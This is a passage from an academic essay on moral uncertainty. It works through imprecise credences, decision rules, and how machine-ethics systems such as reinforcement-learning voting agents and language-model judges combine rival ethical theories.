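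Many philosophers think that people have, or should have, imprecise credences in such cases. They represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, compares the set to a committee that decides by unanimous vote. If Alice's set includes every credence in utilitarianism from 0.5 to 0.7, the charity's lead ranges from −1 to 1.8. The members of her committee disagree, so her credences do not settle the choice. If her credences ranged only from 0.6 to 0.7, every member would favour the charity and the imprecision would not affect her choice.

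In *Decision Theory*, Thoma describes a rule called Liberal, which permits an act if it is best according to at least one function in the set. Alice may then choose either the bench or the charity. Adam Elga objected that such permissive rules allow people to make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off.

Suppose Alice's credence in utilitarianism ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and she receives two requests for help in turn. Agreeing to the first would be 15 units better than refusing on utilitarianism and 10 units worse on deontology. Agreeing to the second would be 10 units worse on utilitarianism and 15 units better on deontology. Liberal allows her to refuse the first request, because refusing is best if her credence in utilitarianism is below 0.4, and to refuse the second, because refusing is best if that credence is above 0.6. Agreeing to both would have been 5 units better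 than refusing both on either theory.

A stricter rule, Brian Weatherson's Caprice, avoids this. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains that Caprice permits a series of choices only if at least one function in the set supports all of them. No single credence is both below 0.4 and above 0.6, so Alice may not refuse both requests. Elga also objected to rules that always select one act, because they would give Alice precise betting odds and leave little reason to call her credences imprecise.

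Carr has a different objection, which she illustrates with another of Elga's examples. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, but so does any exact range. If the right range is 0.2 to 0.8, it is hard to see why it should not end at 0.80001 instead. Carr argues that people can have a precise credence in such cases and be uncertain whether it is the right one to have.

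The objection is serious for a theory of rational belief, but less serious for Alice's decision. Moving the top of her range from 0.7 to 0.70001 doesn't change whether she should buy the bench. The exact boundary matters only if it is near 4/7.

MacAskill and Ord concede that real people may lack even imprecise credences in moral theories. If so, a set of probability functions also misdescribes Alice. She might still be able to use the model on Shafer's view of decision theory, which is that people construct probabilities and preferences when they analyse a decision. An expected utility calculation is then an argument that compares the decision to a gamble in a game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. On this view, Alice can conclude from the calculation that she should give the money away if she accepts the scores and is willing to act on a credence above 4/7. This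 can help her even if she had no credence in utilitarianism beforehand, but it gives her no reason to choose 0.6.

### When there is no exact answer

The scores may also be imprecise. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares imprecise choiceworthiness to the latitude of Chile, which runs from 17 to 56 degrees south. That range reflects the country's length rather than any doubt about its location. Similarly, a moral theory might imply that breaking a promise is bad by somewhere between 2 and 6 units, with no exact figure to discover.

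Two theories with imprecise scores are difficult to combine. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, and there are two acceptable ways, *x* and *y*, of making each theory's scores precise:

| | Theory 1, *x* | Theory 1, *y* | Theory 2, *x* | Theory 2, *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Option B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If she pairs *x* with *x* and *y* with *y*, A wins the first comparison by 4.5 to 1 and B wins the second by 2 to 0, so under a rule like Liberal she may choose either. If she pairs each *x* with the other theory's *y*, A wins both comparisons, by 2.5 to 1.5 and by 2 to 1.5, so she must choose A. Neither theory implies that either pairing is the correct one.

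She could avoid an arbitrary choice by using all four pairings, but *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* argues that this can misrepresent her doubts. In its example, someone buying a small gift for a friend is certain that either generosity or thrift has value, but doesn't know which. If every pairing is included, the buyer may have to decide as if neither had value. The paper's preferred solution is to drop the theories and compare the acts directly, using hypotheses such as "this act is imprecisely good, but definitely worse than that one".

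There may also be choices in which neither option is better, yet the options are not equally good. Thoma discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. If the options were equally good, any small improvement to one would settle the choice. But if a neighbour offered to bring his mother a meal once a week while he was away, he would probably still be torn. Equal credences in two theories with equal stakes cannot represent this, because they produce a tie that the neighbour's offer would break.

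He could also be uncertain whether there is a fact about which option is better. Suppose he has 0.5 credence that staying with his mother is better by 10 units, 0.1 that joining the Resistance is better by 10, and 0.4 that there is no exact answer. If there is no exact answer, he may assign any value from 5 units in favor of staying to 5 in favor of joining. The first two hypotheses give staying an expected lead of 4 units, and the third changes that lead by at most 2 in either direction. He should therefore stay, despite his large credence that there is no exact answer. If he instead had 0.3 credence in each of the first two hypotheses, the lead would range from −2 to 2 and the choice would remain open. If there is no exact answer, further reflection might convince him of that, but it would not settle which option he should choose.

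### Testing a short list on one decision

A person can test a short list without describing the grand world. She first splits each family of theories into the versions she takes seriously. She then varies her credences, and the exchange rates between the theories' scores, over the range she finds reasonable. Finally, she estimates how much the theories she has left out could matter. If the same option comes out best throughout, the list is good enough for that decision.

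For the last step, let *L* be the leading option's expected lead on the named theories, *k* her credence that none of them is true, and *M* the most by which she thinks an omitted theory could favour the other option. The leading option stays ahead if (1 − *k*)*L* is greater than *kM*, which means that *k* must be below

*L*/(*L* + *M*).

Suppose Alice works for a company that sells heaters. She discovers a fault that will burn some customers, and she can warn them at little cost to the company. Warning them is better by 12 units on act utilitarianism, 15 on rule utilitarianism, 10 on deontology with exceptions and 20 on strict deontology. All four favour the warning, so changing her credences among them or the exchange rates between them cannot reverse the result. With the credences in the earlier table, warning them is better by 12.65 units in expectation. If no omitted theory favours silence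 by more than 20 units, she could give omitted theories up to 38% credence and the decision would stay the same.

A short list works well for choices like this one, where the versions all favour the same option by a wide margin. But the test covers only the doubts that the person thinks to include. The limit of 20 units is also an assumption, and an unknown theory with far higher stakes could exceed it.

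Alice's choice between the bench and the charity fails the test at every step. The charity's lead disappears if she moves just 0.025 of her credence from act to rule utilitarianism, or if she increases all the deontological scores by 12.5%. If an omitted theory could favour the bench by 20 units, a 2% credence in omitted theories could reverse the result. Short lists are unreliable for choices like this, where the families conflict and the versions within a family disagree. Alice can still use the test to see which doubts are worth more thought, such as whether she should judge her promise by its own consequences or by those of a general rule. She could also look for an option that does well on more of the theories, such as buying a cheaper bench and giving the rest of the money to the charity.

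## Theories as reward functions in artificial agents

Alice can add theories to her list when a decision looks close, but someone who builds such a list into a machine has to write down each theory's scores in advance, usually without knowing which choices the machine will face. In 2017, Kyle Bogosian proposed building machines that are fundamentally uncertain about morality. According to *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), he argued that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and that a machine that follows a single theory is unlikely to have the right one when so many are in dispute. Bogosian's machine would instead hold credences in several theories and combine their verdicts with the voting methods MacAskill developed for people.

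Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, who edited the journal issue that included his paper, point out in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* that the approach seems to assume that one moral theory is correct and that each existing theory has some chance of being that theory. They note that many moral theorists would dispute this. They also suspect that the approach suits consequentialists, who are more open to compromise than absolutists. They add that a designer could avoid the problem by keeping a human involved in the machine's decisions.

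### A score for every step

Unlike Bogosian, Ecoffet and Lehman wrote algorithms. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number called a reward after each action and learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total. They replaced the single reward with one choiceworthiness function for each theory. The function *W*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is theory *i*'s score for taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s*′. Each theory also has a credence *C*ᵢ, which the designer sets from their own beliefs or from a survey and which the agent never revises.

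They tested the agents in gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the basic version, a trolley is heading for *X* people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns and harms one bystander instead.

| | Switch (one person harmed) | Do nothing (*X* people harmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −*X* |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

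Utilitarianism here counts everyone harmed, and deontology counts only the harm that the agent causes.

The simplest agent maximises expected choiceworthiness. It learns from an ordinary reward, the credence-weighted sum

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = Σ *C*ᵢ × *W*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), summing over every theory *i*.

With equal credences, the agent should switch if *X* is above 2. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried a "boosted" deontology that scores switching at −10 instead of −1. The boosted version ranks the options the same way, but an agent with equal credences should now switch only if *X* is above 11. Since *X* ranged from 1 to 10 in the experiments, the agent would never switch. Neither theory determines whether −1 or −10 is correct, so Ecoffet and Lehman looked for rules that do not depend on the units.

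Another difficulty arises when an agent makes a series of choices, because how good an action is according to one theory depends on what the agent will do next, which depends partly on the other theories. In one gridworld, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but first it has to lie to a guard. Utilitarianism favours lying and then pushing, while deontology opposes both. Q-learning, a standard learning method, scores each action as if the same theory would also control the next one. Utilitarianism's vote for lying is therefore strong enough to win, but utilitarianism is then outvoted on pushing. The agent lies but doesn't stop the trolley, which is worse than doing nothing according to deontology and no better according to utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by scoring each action assuming the agent will keep following the compromise between the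 theories.

### Two ways of voting

Their first rule, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes. At each step, a separate neural network for each theory can cast any number of votes for or against each action. The program weights the votes by credence, takes the action with the highest total and deducts from each theory's budget for the votes cast. Each network is trained to use its budget to maximize its own theory's total score. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no network could raise that score by changing only its own votes.

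The problem of individuation arose when Ecoffet and Lehman considered giving more likely theories larger voting budgets instead of weighting their votes. Suppose that each theory's budget equals its credence, that casting *v* votes uses *v*² of that budget, and that the agent has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Utilitarianism can then cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes for switching and deontology √0.4 ≈ 0.63 against, so the agent switches. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with 0.2 credence apiece, each can cast √0.2 ≈ 0.45 votes, for a total of 0.89, and the agent does nothing. Weighting the votes avoids this, as long as both versions vote as the original did.

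Under Nash voting, the agent's choice in the basic trolley problem did not depend on *X*, the number of people in danger. The agent makes only one decision, so neither network gains anything by saving votes. Both use all their votes, and the theory with more credence wins whether *X* is 2 or 10. When each episode contained two trolley problems, with a new value of *X* in the second, the networks saved votes if the first problem had low stakes, and the agent's choices became somewhat sensitive to *X*.

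Another gridworld offered a compromise:

| | Push the man | Switch (two people harmed) | Do nothing (*X* people harmed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is the second-best option under both theories if *X* is above 2. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never chose it, because the theory with slightly more credence could always impose its first choice. The agent sometimes chose this compromise if the networks were trained without information about which theory they were voting against.

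Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the two credences were fairly close. It was also sensitive to the number of people in danger, which may seem surprising, since with two options it usually just follows the majority of credence. The difference is that Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's variance over all the states the agent meets. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

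Σ *C*ᵢ × (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *μ*ᵢ(*s*)) / *σ*ᵢ,

where *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total score that theory *i* can expect after action *a*, *μ*ᵢ(*s*) is the mean of those totals across the available actions, and *σ*ᵢ² is the average variance. A theory therefore has more influence in a choice where its stakes are higher than usual.

Variance voting did badly in the "doomsday" version, which adds a third option to the basic problem. This option scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, so it is never the best option on either theory. Yet adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. To see why in a simplified case, suppose that each episode is a single choice and that *X* is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10. The standard deviations are then about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. When *X* is 10, utilitarianism favours switching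 by 9/2.6 = 3.5 and deontology opposes it by 1/0.5 = 2, so the agent switches if its credence in deontology is below 63%. With the doomsday option, the standard deviations rise to about 140 and 4.5. The margins for and against switching shrink to 0.06 and 0.22, so the agent switches only if its credence in deontology is below 22%.

Designers could remove options that no theory favours before the vote. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding a third theory that favours doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would bring the doomsday option back. This option did not affect Nash voting in their example.

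The choice of training cases has a similar effect. If *X* had ranged from 1 to 100 in the simplified calculation, an agent facing 10 people would switch only if its credence in deontology was below 14%, instead of 63%. Its theories and current options would be the same in both cases, but training on larger disasters would make 10 people count for less in its decision.

The trained agents choose among four moves at every step, so their exact thresholds differ from these. The published results are also only qualitative. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each agent once, and where training did not converge, they picked the result that seemed closest to an equilibrium. Training failed to converge most often with Nash voting.

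### What the numbers stand for

The experiments compare ways of combining two sets of scores, but don't test whether the scores represent the theories. In the basic problem, "deontology" is a score of −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing. A deontologist whose only rule is never to use a person as a means would allow the agent to switch, just as she would allow Edward to turn his trolley, so her scores could both be 0. Suppose an agent that uses Nash voting for a single decision has 0.4 credence in utilitarianism and 0.6 in deontology. With the original scores, it does nothing. If half of the 0.6 belongs to the milder deontology, which is indifferent between the options and so casts no vote, utilitarianism beats the strict version by 0.4 to 0.3 and the agent switches.

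Even the strict version loses the distinction between wrong and bad when a designer turns it into a reward. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain that good and bad come in degrees, while right and wrong do not. A score of −1 for a wrong act works like a small amount of badness, so two such acts count as twice as bad as one, and a large enough benefit on another theory can outweigh them.

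Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss whether a response is fitting, which depends on the agent's reasons. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, but someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does not, although the act is the same. They note that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no justification except that it maximised its reward. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents could do slightly better by reporting which theory's votes decided the matter, but they could not explain why that theory gave switching a score of −1.

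It is also hard to tell from an agent's behaviour that it is morally uncertain. Once the variances settle, variance voting is equivalent to learning from a single reward, a weighted sum of the theories' scores. An agent trained on that sum from the start would act the same way without having any theories or credences. A morally uncertain person would change her mind when she heard a good argument, but Ecoffet and Lehman's agents cannot. Their designers can enter new credences without retraining the agents, but nothing the agents experience changes those credences. The paper leaves it to future research to develop agents that update their own credences or work out new theories.

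### Credences that change with the context

Szabo and Modgil let credences change in response to the situation rather than to moral arguments. Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It has time to save only one of two rooms. The right room contains an unconscious patient who will die without help, and the left room contains insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade continues. FROBO's one deontological rule, to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, favours the right room. Its utilitarian calculation favours the left room, but depends on predicting that the blockade will last, and a small robot with little time may predict badly.

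FROBO starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For each room, it multiplies its credence in each theory by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how well the theory works under the circumstances. This number is 0.1 for utilitarianism in the left room and 1 in the other three cases. For the left room, the products are 0.06 and 0.4, which become about 0.13 and 0.87 when rescaled to sum to 1. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. FROBO therefore has two different credences in utilitarianism at the same time, one for each act.

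A more cautious method takes the smaller of the two numbers instead of multiplying them. For the left room, that gives credences of 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in deontology. Szabo and Modgil apply the method to an example in which the left room scores 1 on utilitarianism and 0 on deontology, and the right room scores 0 and 3. The expected scores are 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so FROBO saves the patient. FROBO would make the same choice without the adjustment, since the original credences give expected scores of 0.6 and 1.2.

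In another example, the adjustment does change the decision. FROBO divides its credence between act utilitarianism and two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows moral rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they do not. A rule about saving lives covers the patient, but no rule covers the insulin. FROBO's computing power is even more limited here, so every calculation gets a multiplier of 0.1, while the rule gets 1.

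| | Credence for the left room | Left room's score | Credence for the right room | Right room's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |

The left room's expected score is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 4) = 2.2, and the right room's is (0.13 × 0) + (0.87 × 3) = 2.61. FROBO goes right, although the left room scores higher under both theories.

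This violates the weak Pareto principle, that an option every theory ranks higher should win. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same can happen with any adjustment flexible enough to produce every possible set of credences, if the agent maximises expected choiceworthiness. They do not think this is necessarily a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox. In one example of the paradox, at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in four of the six largest departments, largely because more of them applied to departments with low admission rates.

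The comparison is not convincing. At Berkeley, the weights for men and women differed because they had applied to different departments. FROBO is choosing between two rooms under one set of theories, and the left room is better by 1 unit whichever theory is true. Any single pair of credences would therefore make the left room's expected value 1 unit higher. The right room scores higher only because FROBO uses a different pair of credences to evaluate it.

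The result also depends on where each theory's scale starts, which should not matter on an interval scale. If we add 1 to both of the act utilitarian scores, the left room still scores higher on that theory by the same amount. But the left room's expected score rises to 2.8 and the right room's only to 2.74, so FROBO now goes left. With a single pair of credences, adding the same number to all of a theory's scores would raise both expected scores equally, so the choice could not change.

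The adjustment confuses doubt about the facts with doubt about the theory. FROBO has learned that it may be wrong about the blockade, but nothing that makes utilitarianism less likely to be true. In the standard model, uncertainty about the blockade is descriptive and belongs in the scores. Suppose keeping the insulin would save 20 people if the blockade continued and nobody if it ended. A utilitarian would keep it if the chance of the blockade continuing was above 1 in 20. Knowing that its forecasts are poor, FROBO might lower that chance from 90% to 50%, but a utilitarian would still keep the insulin. Multiplying FROBO's credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 ignores how wrong the forecast would have to be to change that decision.

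A small robot may be unable to estimate how unreliable its own forecasts are. In that case, a rough discount on theories that need long calculations could be a sensible safeguard, though it would be clearer to call the discount a measure of reliability than a moral credence.

Some of Szabo and Modgil's other examples do involve moral doubt. One is a rule against vehicles in a park, which seems mistaken when an ambulance needs to reach an injured person. This case is a reason to doubt the rule itself, or to prefer a version with an exception for emergencies. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their credences by either method, or that machines should.

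### Belief or share of the population?

The adjustment is even harder to interpret because Szabo and Modgil's credences stand for shares of a population. If 60% of the public are utilitarians, FROBO's slow processor does not change that percentage.

The share of people who favour a theory can differ from their average credence in it. Suppose everyone in a town has 0.51 credence in utilitarianism and 0.49 in deontology. A survey asking which theory they favour would find 100% support for utilitarianism, although their average credence in it is only 0.51. In another town, half the people are certain of utilitarianism and the other half are certain of deontology. A machine that represented either town by its average credences would give the two theories nearly equal weight, but only the people in the first town are morally uncertain.

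A person's credence in a theory and the share of the population that accepts it also respond to different evidence. A good argument against utilitarianism should lower a person's credence in it straight away, but it changes the share only once it persuades some utilitarians. A larger survey can correct an estimate of the share without giving anyone a reason to change their mind about ethics.

The reasons for giving a theory influence also depend on whether credences describe an electorate or one agent's beliefs. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a credence as the fraction of an imagined electorate that supports a theory, and they want each theory to have a proportional say. This can be fair to real voters, since they have to live with the result. But if the credences are one agent's beliefs, there are no voters to treat unfairly, and the agent should give each theory whatever weight leads to better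 choices. In a related criticism of Bogosian's proposal, Boddington and colleagues say that a procedure for choosing among theories can turn into a political method for settling the claims of their supporters. Such a method may be what a public machine needs, but it represents disagreement among people rather than an agent's own uncertainty.

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, explicitly redefine credence as the share of the population that holds a theory, or equivalently the chance that a randomly chosen person holds it. They also start from an experiment rather than a list of theories. In the experiment, 99 Dutch car commuters each said whether they supported 16 possible transport schemes. Each scheme would raise or lower car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and traffic deaths by 5 a year.

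A statistical method called latent class analysis then sorted the commuters into groups with similar preferences and estimated how much weight each group gave to the four consequences. The researchers treat each group's set of weights as a moral theory:

| Group | Share | Tax | Travel time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | −2.56 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
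| Want it all | 65% | −0.97 | −0.33 | −1.92 | −1.41 |
| Efficient | 22% | −1.02 | −1.72 | −0.75 | −0.36 |

These theories have no traditional names, and Martinho and colleagues deliberately avoid matching them to utilitarianism or deontology. This is an advantage because the weights come from people's choices, not from a designer's idea of what deontologists think. But the weights may not represent moral views at all. The efficient group gave 20 minutes of extra travel nearly five times as much weight as five extra deaths, and a commuter can vote against a longer journey without believing it is morally worse than five deaths.

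The number of theories depended on the researchers' judgement. They tried one to four groups and compared them using a standard measure that balances fit to the data against complexity. The measure pointed to four or more groups, but they chose three because more would be hard to interpret. A different sample or cut-off could have produced a different list.

They then compared a "morally certain" system, which uses one set of weights for the whole population, with a "morally uncertain" one, which averages the three groups' utilities according to the groups' shares. The two systems chose differently in 85 of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of policies, or 1.7%. Martinho and colleagues conclude that moral uncertainty is worth capturing. But in this model, each group's utility is a weighted sum of the four consequences, so the average across groups is another weighted sum. The uncertain system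 therefore makes the same choices as a morally certain system with weights of about −1.21 for tax, −0.61 for travel time, −1.44 for injuries and −1.07 for deaths. The 85 cases show that two sets of weights can lead to different choices, as any two different sets could.

### Learning rewards and reasons

Some researchers leave out the list of theories and instead make the agent uncertain about its reward function. Such an agent assumes there is one correct function, spreads its credence over many candidates, and treats what people say and do as evidence about which is correct. In 2016, David Abel and colleagues applied this idea to ethics, proposing an agent that looks for a single hidden "true" ethical utility function (discussed by Knoks and Slavkovik).

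The candidate reward functions don't have to be sorted into utilitarian and deontological ones. An agent that, like Nora, is unsure how much a promise weighs could have one candidate for each weight between 0 and 20. It would also have a reason to ask people questions, because the answers could change what it does, whereas an agent with fixed credences gains nothing by asking.

This approach requires all the candidates to share a scale, the assumption Ecoffet and Lehman wanted to avoid. They suggest it may be possible to infer a common scale from people's judgements about what to do when they are morally uncertain. The agent also gives zero credence to any function outside its set of candidates.

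Other systems keep the theories but drop the credences. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, by Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), the people responsible for a machine rank its theories, with ties allowed. Each theory evaluates outcomes by one or more considerations. A consideration can be a number, such as utility, or a record of whether the agent broke a duty, so deontology doesn't need an invented score of −1.

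Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits the two hours until his next delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, 15% that only Hal dies, 15% that only Carla dies, and 10% that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has −8.4. Under a duty not to steal, stealing would simply count as a violation.

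The machine judges each possible outcome in hindsight. An outcome counts as regrettable if it violates a theory that another action could have satisfied, and if the chosen action was more likely than that alternative to violate the theory. The machine prefers the action least likely to lead to a regrettable outcome. This avoids assigning a utility to theft, but a ranking of theories contains less information than credences. Ranking deontology above utilitarianism does not show whether the people responsible for the machine are nearly certain of deontology or almost undecided, and new evidence can have no effect until it is strong enough to reverse the order.

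An agent can also add to its list if the list consists of reasons instead of theories. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a human judge tells the agent what it should have done and why. If the agent has no rule linking that reason to that duty, it adds one. It then ranks this rule above the rules it had followed. In one example, the agent waits in front of a bridge while someone is drowning. The judge tells the agent it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The agent already has that rule, so it only moves the rule above the one that made it wait.

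This is a simple form of awareness growth, since the judge can supply a consideration that the designer never listed. But the agent does not assign a credence to the new rule or account for the possibility that the judge is wrong. After a single correction, it puts rescue first in every similar situation, whereas a morally uncertain person might only become more confident that rescue matters more.

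## Ethical theories in language models

A designer who writes a reward function for deontology has to decide how bad it is to divert a trolley. Language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, seem to let the designer avoid that decision. The designer can tell the model to judge as a deontologist would, and the model scores actions using what it has learned about deontology.

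### Five judges and a robot looking for milk

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) presents AMULED, a complete system built on this idea. An agent first learns a task by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no regard to ethics. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judges the actions open to the agent, and the agent trains again with those judgements as its reward. A penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour keeps the agent from forgetting the task.

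The prompt, which is the text given to the model, describes five "moral clusters" containing 21 theories:

| Cluster | Theories |
|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Classical, preference and rule utilitarianism, ethical egoism, prioritarianism |
| Deontological | Kantian ethics, prima facie duties, rights-based ethics, divine command theory |
| Virtue | Aristotelian, neo-Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics |
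| Care | Noddings's care ethics, particularism, Ubuntu, feminist ethics |
| Social justice | Rawlsian justice, contractarianism, the capabilities approach, environmental ethics |

The prompt also describes the agent's situation in words and tells the model to behave as an agent with specified credences. Dubey and colleagues use five such prompts to create five judges, each with a credence of 1 in one cluster and 0 in the rest. The model reasons in writing and then assigns the actions probabilities that add up to 1.

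No one assigns a credence to the clusters themselves. The weights come from a method for combining sensor readings, in which a sensor that disagrees with the others counts for less:

1. Measure the distance between each pair of judges. This is the entropy of their averaged probabilities minus the average of their separate entropies.
2. Average each judge's distance from the other four. The judge's credibility is proportional to 1 divided by this average.
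3. Multiply the credibility by a number that is higher for judges who spread their probability more evenly, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
4. Average the judges' probabilities using these weights.
5. Combine this average with itself four times by Dempster's rule. When every probability belongs to a single action, this amounts to raising each one to the fifth power and rescaling.

This method can turn mild disagreement into near certainty. Suppose four judges give action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3, and the fifth judge does the reverse. A simple average would give A 0.62. This method gives the four judges 16/17 of the total weight, which raises A's average to 0.68. Taking the fifth power of both actions' averages and renormalizing then raises A to 0.98.

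When two blocs of judges mirror each other like this, their total weights are proportional to the squares of their sizes. Three clusters that favour A therefore outweigh two that favour B by 9 to 4. But if the designers split each of the two that favour B into two clusters that judged exactly as before, B would have four clusters and win by 16 to 9. Equal default weights would also let this split reverse the decision, but squaring makes the number of clusters matter more.

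Agreement between sensors is good evidence because they measure the same thing with separate equipment. AMULED's judges are the same model given five different descriptions, so they may share its mistakes. A moral theory also does not necessarily become less credible when the others disagree with it. If only the care judge detected that an action would wrong someone, the method would discount that judge as if it were a faulty sensor.

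Dubey and colleagues tested the system on two simple simulations. In Finding Milk, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to reach milk. The grid also contains 11 babies, five crying and six asleep, and the robot soothes a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one by entering its square. In Driving and Rescuing, a car on a five-lane road has to avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic.

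The robot learned to treat the babies almost perfectly, and did better than one trained on simulated human feedback. A hand-written reward of 1 for each baby soothed and −1 for each baby woken worked better still. Some of the language model's answers correctly placed a sleeping baby to the right and included an explanation of why waking it would be wrong, but still chose the move to the right. Moving up would have brought the robot just as close to the milk.

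In the driving task, the hand-written reward produced the most grandmother rescues, but also excessive lane changes and collisions. Simulated human feedback led to about ten rescues and four collisions. AMULED produced more rescues than simulated human feedback did, and its driving was still reasonably careful, though it crashed more often than the car with no ethical training.

So a language model's judgements can replace some hand-written rewards, but neither task tests moral uncertainty very hard, because the designers had already decided which behaviour counted as ethical and few theories would disagree with them about, for example, not waking babies. The runs with a single judge are more informative. The consequentialist judge mostly kept the car in its lane and rescued fewer grandmothers than the other judges did, which is surprising because consequentialism is about producing good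 outcomes.

### Weighing reasons instead

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects that AMULED's moral scores affect how an agent pursues its goal but never whether it should pursue it. A team might have good scientific reasons to launch a weather balloon, but launching from any available site would destroy a village's only source of clean water. A system that ranks the sites by their combined moral score will still choose one.

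Yaacov proposes an alternative that nobody has yet built. A language model would first draw up a "moral map" of the people affected and the considerations at stake. It would then look for a way to satisfy all of them. For example, if one patient wants a breeze and another can't bear the cold, a robot nurse could put a quiet fan beside the first instead of opening a window. If no such solution exists, the system would look for a compromise or a way to compensate, and only then weigh the remaining reasons against one another.

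Two layers would constrain this weighing. A universal "moral threshold" would rule out some arguments and outcomes, and a local layer would learn how a community weighs the remaining considerations. A community might put privacy before security, for example, but the threshold would prevent it from denying basic rights to undocumented immigrants.

The two frameworks use credences for different things. Yaacov treats a credence as the weight a reason contributes and rejects the idea that moral disagreement is mainly uncertainty about which theory is true. His system would resemble the view of a pluralist who is certain that both promises and welfare matter. His approach needs no list of rival theories, but it has no obvious way to represent doubt about whether a consideration matters at all.

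The threshold is also controversial. Yaacov would exclude refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, even though an absolutist deontologist would refuse. Most people would probably agree with Yaacov, but if the absolutist were right, the system could never correct the mistake. AMULED has the opposite weakness, since it excludes nothing in advance and relies entirely on the judges' scores.

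### What counts as one theory in a prompt

AMULED's scores depend on the wording of the prompt and the language model that interprets it. If rewording the prompt or replacing GPT-4o-mini changes the scores, the same name refers to a different theory under the formal model. Dubey and colleagues also tried Mistral NeMo and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and the agents' behaviour changed with the model.

The clusters also combine theories that conflict. Ethical egoists think people should pursue their own interests, while classical utilitarians count everyone's interests equally. The prompt puts both under "consequentialist" and leaves their relative weights up to the model. An egoist driver would have little reason to rescue anyone, which may be why the consequentialist judge's answer was so often to stay in the lane, though the experiment cannot confirm this. The care cluster even includes particularism,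 which the prompt labels "Anti-theory".

Other systems specify theories through prompts or training examples. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines the judgements of several language models, and its prompt defines deontology in a couple of sentences. Each model must judge whether "a set of rules or constraints" requires, permits or forbids the behaviour, and has to supply the rules itself. *MoralReason* (2025) trains a model on examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning, which its dataset pairs with 680 ambiguous scenarios. Each theory is therefore whatever the model generalises from those examples.

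A practical test is to change the wording in ways that shouldn't matter and check whether the model's verdicts stay the same. If they don't, a credence of 0.4 in "deontology" isn't a credence in any one theory.

### Do the verdicts stay the same?

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three small models on four scenarios. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts meant to elicit deontological reasoning, three for utilitarianism and three for virtue ethics, without naming the theories. They used another language model to help translate the answers into logical formulas, then checked each pair for contradictions. They found conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology and 7 of 36 for utilitarianism. Conflicts were most frequent among the deontological answers about lying to a mother with dementia whose husband has died, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted.

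That figure probably overstates the instability. One of the deontological prompts appeals to a universal duty to tell the truth, and another to a duty to protect a vulnerable person from harm. A strict Kantian and a follower of W. D. Ross could disagree about the lie for those reasons, so some of the conflicts may be between two versions of deontology. The standard for consistency is also strict. In one pair, the first answer makes the lie's permissibility depend on motives and consequences, while the second makes it depend on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict, but many readers would consider these vague answers roughly compatible.

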